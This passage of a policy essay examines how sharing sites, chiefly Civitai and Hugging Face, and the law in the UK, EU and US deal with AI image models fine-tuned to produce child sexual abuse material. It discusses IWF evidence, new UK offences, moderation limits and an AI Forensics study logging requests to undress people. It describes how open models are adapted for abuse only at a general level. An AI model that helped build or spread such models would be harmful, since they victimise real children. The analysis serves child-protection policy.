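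The wording of any compulsory test therefore matters. The IWF wants assessments to ensure that AI systems "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". A closed model might come close to meeting that standard, because its developer controls who can adapt it and how. Taken literally, the standard would probably rule out every capable open image generator, including those that artists, researchers and small firms use lawfully. A weaker rule could require developers to try altering an open model before release, publish how easily its protections failed, and hold it back if it made abuse much easier than existing models do. That would keep most open models available, but it would mean accepting that offenders will misuse some of them.

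## Removing abusive models from sharing sites

After a developer releases an open model, offenders can share fine-tunes of it made for abuse as easily as hobbyists share fine-tunes for drawing styles. The IWF wants websites to take such models down, and Sexton told MPs in 2025 that he hoped a new law would help. Parliament has since passed that law, but it does little to help sites identify abusive files.

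### Why a shared fine-tune is a separate problem

Hash lists work for pictures that people have already shared, but a fine-tune may contain no pictures. A single LoRA file can produce any number of new images that are not yet on a hash list, so a charity that removes only the images will always be behind the people generating them.

A site can still hash the file itself, as Invoke does, but only after somebody has identified it as an abuse model, so hashing does not help with newly trained fine-tunes.

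Removing a fine-tune also disrupts other users much less than withdrawing its base model. Artists and researchers may rely on the base model, but nobody has a lawful use for a fine-tune built to depict a child's abuse. This makes takedown easier to defend than the IWF's broader demand that AI systems should be impossible to adapt for CSAM.

### Sexton's evidence to MPs

Sexton gave evidence on the Crime and Policing Bill on 27 March 2025, and the IWF published extracts the next day in *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025). He said that AI-made abuse images were already illegal, but people could freely share online the models that made them and guides to using those models. This gave people "a DIY child sexual abuse generation tool".

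Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, asked him how the images affected real children. Sexton replied that offenders collect pictures of a particular victim, and that AI now lets them add to the collection by training a model on it. Some of the victims are survivors of abuse that happened many years ago. In one instance, he said, the IWF had found 128 models, each trained on a specific victim, "so it is not a victimless crime". (The figure counts models. The IWF's headline referred to "dozens" of child victims, so some of the models may have depicted the same child.)

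This is a good answer to the claim that a generated picture harms nobody because nobody was abused to make it. It applies most clearly to models like the 128, whose output shows a real, recognisable person. It applies less directly to pictures of children who don't exist. The case for banning those has to rest on other harms, such as the risk the IWF raised in 2023 that synthetic images make it harder to spot a real child in danger.

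Sexton hoped the bill would give the IWF "some ability to ban, remove, take down this content" and end doubt about what is legal. He said that doubt sometimes leads people to do things they might not have done had they known they were breaking the law. He gave no figures in the published extracts, but the argument is plausible for someone who finds an abuse model on an ordinary website and assumes it is legal. It is much less plausible for the person who trained the model on abuse images, since possessing those images was already a crime.

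### The UK offences

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition covers both a LoRA file and a website that runs one. People have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had, or if someone sent them the file without being asked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

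The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for, so it leaves out general-purpose image generators. A member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to make providers of these generators assess whether people could use them to create abuse images, according to the explanatory note UK Parliament published with it.

Since 2015 it has been a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess guidance on sexually abusing children. In its *Criminal Justice Bill Report Stage Briefing* (2024), the IWF complained that the offence covered only the abuse of real children and left out "pseudo photographs", the legal term for images made to look like photographs. The new Act also extends the offence to guidance on creating abuse images, and creates a separate offence in Scotland with a maximum sentence of three years.

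The most important part for a model-sharing site is an exemption: a site that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know at the time that the file was an abuse model and removes it promptly once it does know. A well-supported report from the IWF's analysts could give the site that knowledge, after which leaving the file up would risk prosecution. This is close to the takedown power Sexton wanted, although the IWF gains no power to order a removal. Managers who consent to the offence or connive at it can also be prosecuted.

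The exemption for hosts gives a site little reason to look for abusive models, though, because it depends only on what the host knew. Ordinary suppliers lose their defence if they had cause to suspect what they were supplying. A site that never examines its uploads is therefore safer under this offence than one that examines them and is slow to act. A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who run or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. That would apply to a forum run for offenders, but not to a general site that moderates badly.

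The image-generator offence is also limited geographically, covering acts committed abroad only when UK nationals or UK organisations commit them. Hugging Face has an office in New York, and a prosecutor would presumably have to show that the company had done something within the UK.

None of these offences took effect when the bill became law in April 2026. The government has to bring them into force separately. In late August, 17 months after Sexton gave evidence, the official text still marked them as prospective.

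### The law in the EU and the US

The European Union has concentrated on sexual deepfakes, fake intimate images of real people, most of whom are adults. One of two measures described in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), is a 2024 directive that requires member states to criminalise creating a sexually explicit fake of someone and then making it available to the public. The directive does not cover the model that produced the fake.

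The second measure, which the European Parliament approved in June 2026, goes further by banning AI systems designed to create intimate images without consent. It also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating such images, and it extends to AI-made CSAM. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, provided the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, formally adopted it.

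*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the objection that a ban on "nudify" apps misses the tools that people can use on Hugging Face without an app. The ban may still cover these tools, because a tool on a website can also be an AI system without reasonable safeguards. It is less clear who would be responsible for them, since Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as aimed at the companies that develop these systems and the people who misuse them, and a site that hosts someone else's model is neither.

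American federal law mostly concerns images. It prohibits AI-made CSAM that is indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, when the person shown reports them. Neither law has an equivalent of the UK offence of possessing a model built for abuse. In a July 2026 letter to Hugging Face, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan relied on the company's own content policy and cited no statute that it had broken.

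### How a site can judge a model it cannot look at

Moderators can decide whether to remove a photograph by looking at it, but opening a model file shows them very little because it is a mass of numbers. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who studied moderation at Hugging Face, Civitai and the software-sharing site GitHub, described AI models as unusually difficult to moderate because they can both contain content and be open-ended tools. Sites have rules for removing illegal content, but it is much harder to write a rule for a tool that some people use lawfully and others do not.

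Moderators therefore start with the information surrounding the file. The uploader usually writes a description and may add sample images, and other users can report the model. These clues are often enough. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on a video model of an actress. The model's description referred to a film released when she was 15. Its file name did not mention pornography, but the uploader had stored it alongside many models clearly intended for pornography. A person who looked at the whole folder would probably have caught it, even though a filter that checked only file names would have missed it. The weakness of this approach is that the uploader supplies most of the evidence.

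Running the model gives better evidence, and for adult deepfakes a site can do this safely. AI Forensics tested image-editing models on a picture of a woman who did not exist. An equally direct test for CSAM would need a legal defence like the UK's testing defence. Without one, a site can check whether a model produces adult nudity, but many lawful models do, so the result is weak evidence that someone built the model to abuse children.

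### Civitai's restrictions

Civitai lets users download models or generate pictures on its site. Generation is easier to control because every request passes through the company's suppliers. After an investigation by 404 Media, OctoML, which ran the generator at the time, added a filter for sexual content. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, a message on Civitai's Discord channel said the filter was "very conservative" and would probably block some harmless images.

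In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai went further than the Thorn commitments it had signed and banned all models of real people. The ban also excludes harmless portraits and parodies, but moderators no longer have to guess what an uploader intends to do with a model of a particular actress.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times, and the great majority depicted women. These figures cover deepfakes of people in general and do not show how many models were made to abuse children.

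In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the UK, citing the burden of complying with the Online Safety Act. The block kept most British users off the site but did not remove any models.

Users had meanwhile re-uploaded many of the banned models of real people to Hugging Face, so the ban had partly shifted the moderation problem from one site to another.

### Hugging Face and the AI Forensics study

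Hugging Face is far larger, with over 2.9 million models by July 2026. The best-known model to disappear from it is Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stanford study of LAION-5B had recommended that sites stop distributing versions of this model that lacked safety measures. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published the model on Hugging Face, rather than Hugging Face itself, deleted it from its usual page and gave no public reason. Other people had copies, and the model remained in use.

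Bouchaud and Semenzin studied Hugging Face's "Spaces", small apps, mostly made by users, that run a model in a web browser with nothing to install. They collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or picture that a user supplied. Because this method would miss a safeguard built into the model itself, the researchers also tested the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. Seven of nine undressed the woman in the test picture.

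To find out what people requested, the researchers set up Spaces that logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. An AI classifier, which the researchers checked on a sample, rated 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women.

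The classifier labelled 6.7% of the sexual requests as targeting a minor, or about 53 requests in the week. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard their overall figure for sexual requests as a minimum, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts, so nobody can tell how many people made the 1,081 requests. Even so, about 53 requests targeting minors in a week on a few unadvertised apps is a serious finding.

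Hugging Face prohibits sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent. According to Hassan's letter, the company told the press that it acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers had adopted and was working on the problem. It also said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what it had tried and how many tools it had removed. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

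Even if the company can't inspect every request, it could test each app once, which is a much smaller job than watching every user. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the web page for the study, describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce intimate fakes. The page gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many lawful apps the prototype would flag by mistake.

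Hugging Face's handling of a different kind of dangerous model suggests that it mainly reacts to individual complaints. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others online.

### What takedown achieves when copies remain

Closing a Space stops everyone who was using it, because it runs on a remote computer, but after a model file is taken down, people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. The people in the AI Forensics experiment were using a free tool in a browser, and at least some of them probably lack the skill or equipment to run a model at home. Takedown is likely to work best against people like these.

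Some evidence also suggests that removing files from a few large sites would help. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI video disproportionately comes from a small number of models, whose variants spread largely through a small number of sites. If those sites enforced their rules, many users would have to search harder. But the study covers sexual video in general, and offenders who want CSAM have more reason than most to keep searching. A request to Hugging Face would not affect the dark web forums where they already trade models. The IWF's account of Sexton's evidence omits where analysts found the 128 models, so it is impossible to tell how many of them stricter policies at the big sites would have caught.

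The UK possession offence could cover some of the copies that takedown cannot remove. Once it is in force, police who find an abuse model on a suspect's computer will be able to bring a charge even if they find no images. The Act also lets border officers require travellers to unlock a device if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying CSAM, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Both powers can be used only when the police or border force already have a suspect.

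Removing a model from a sharing site is only a partial remedy, but it still helps the survivors Sexton described. Each person who downloads a model trained on a victim can make new images of her indefinitely, so a site helps her much more by removing the file after ten downloads than after ten thousand.
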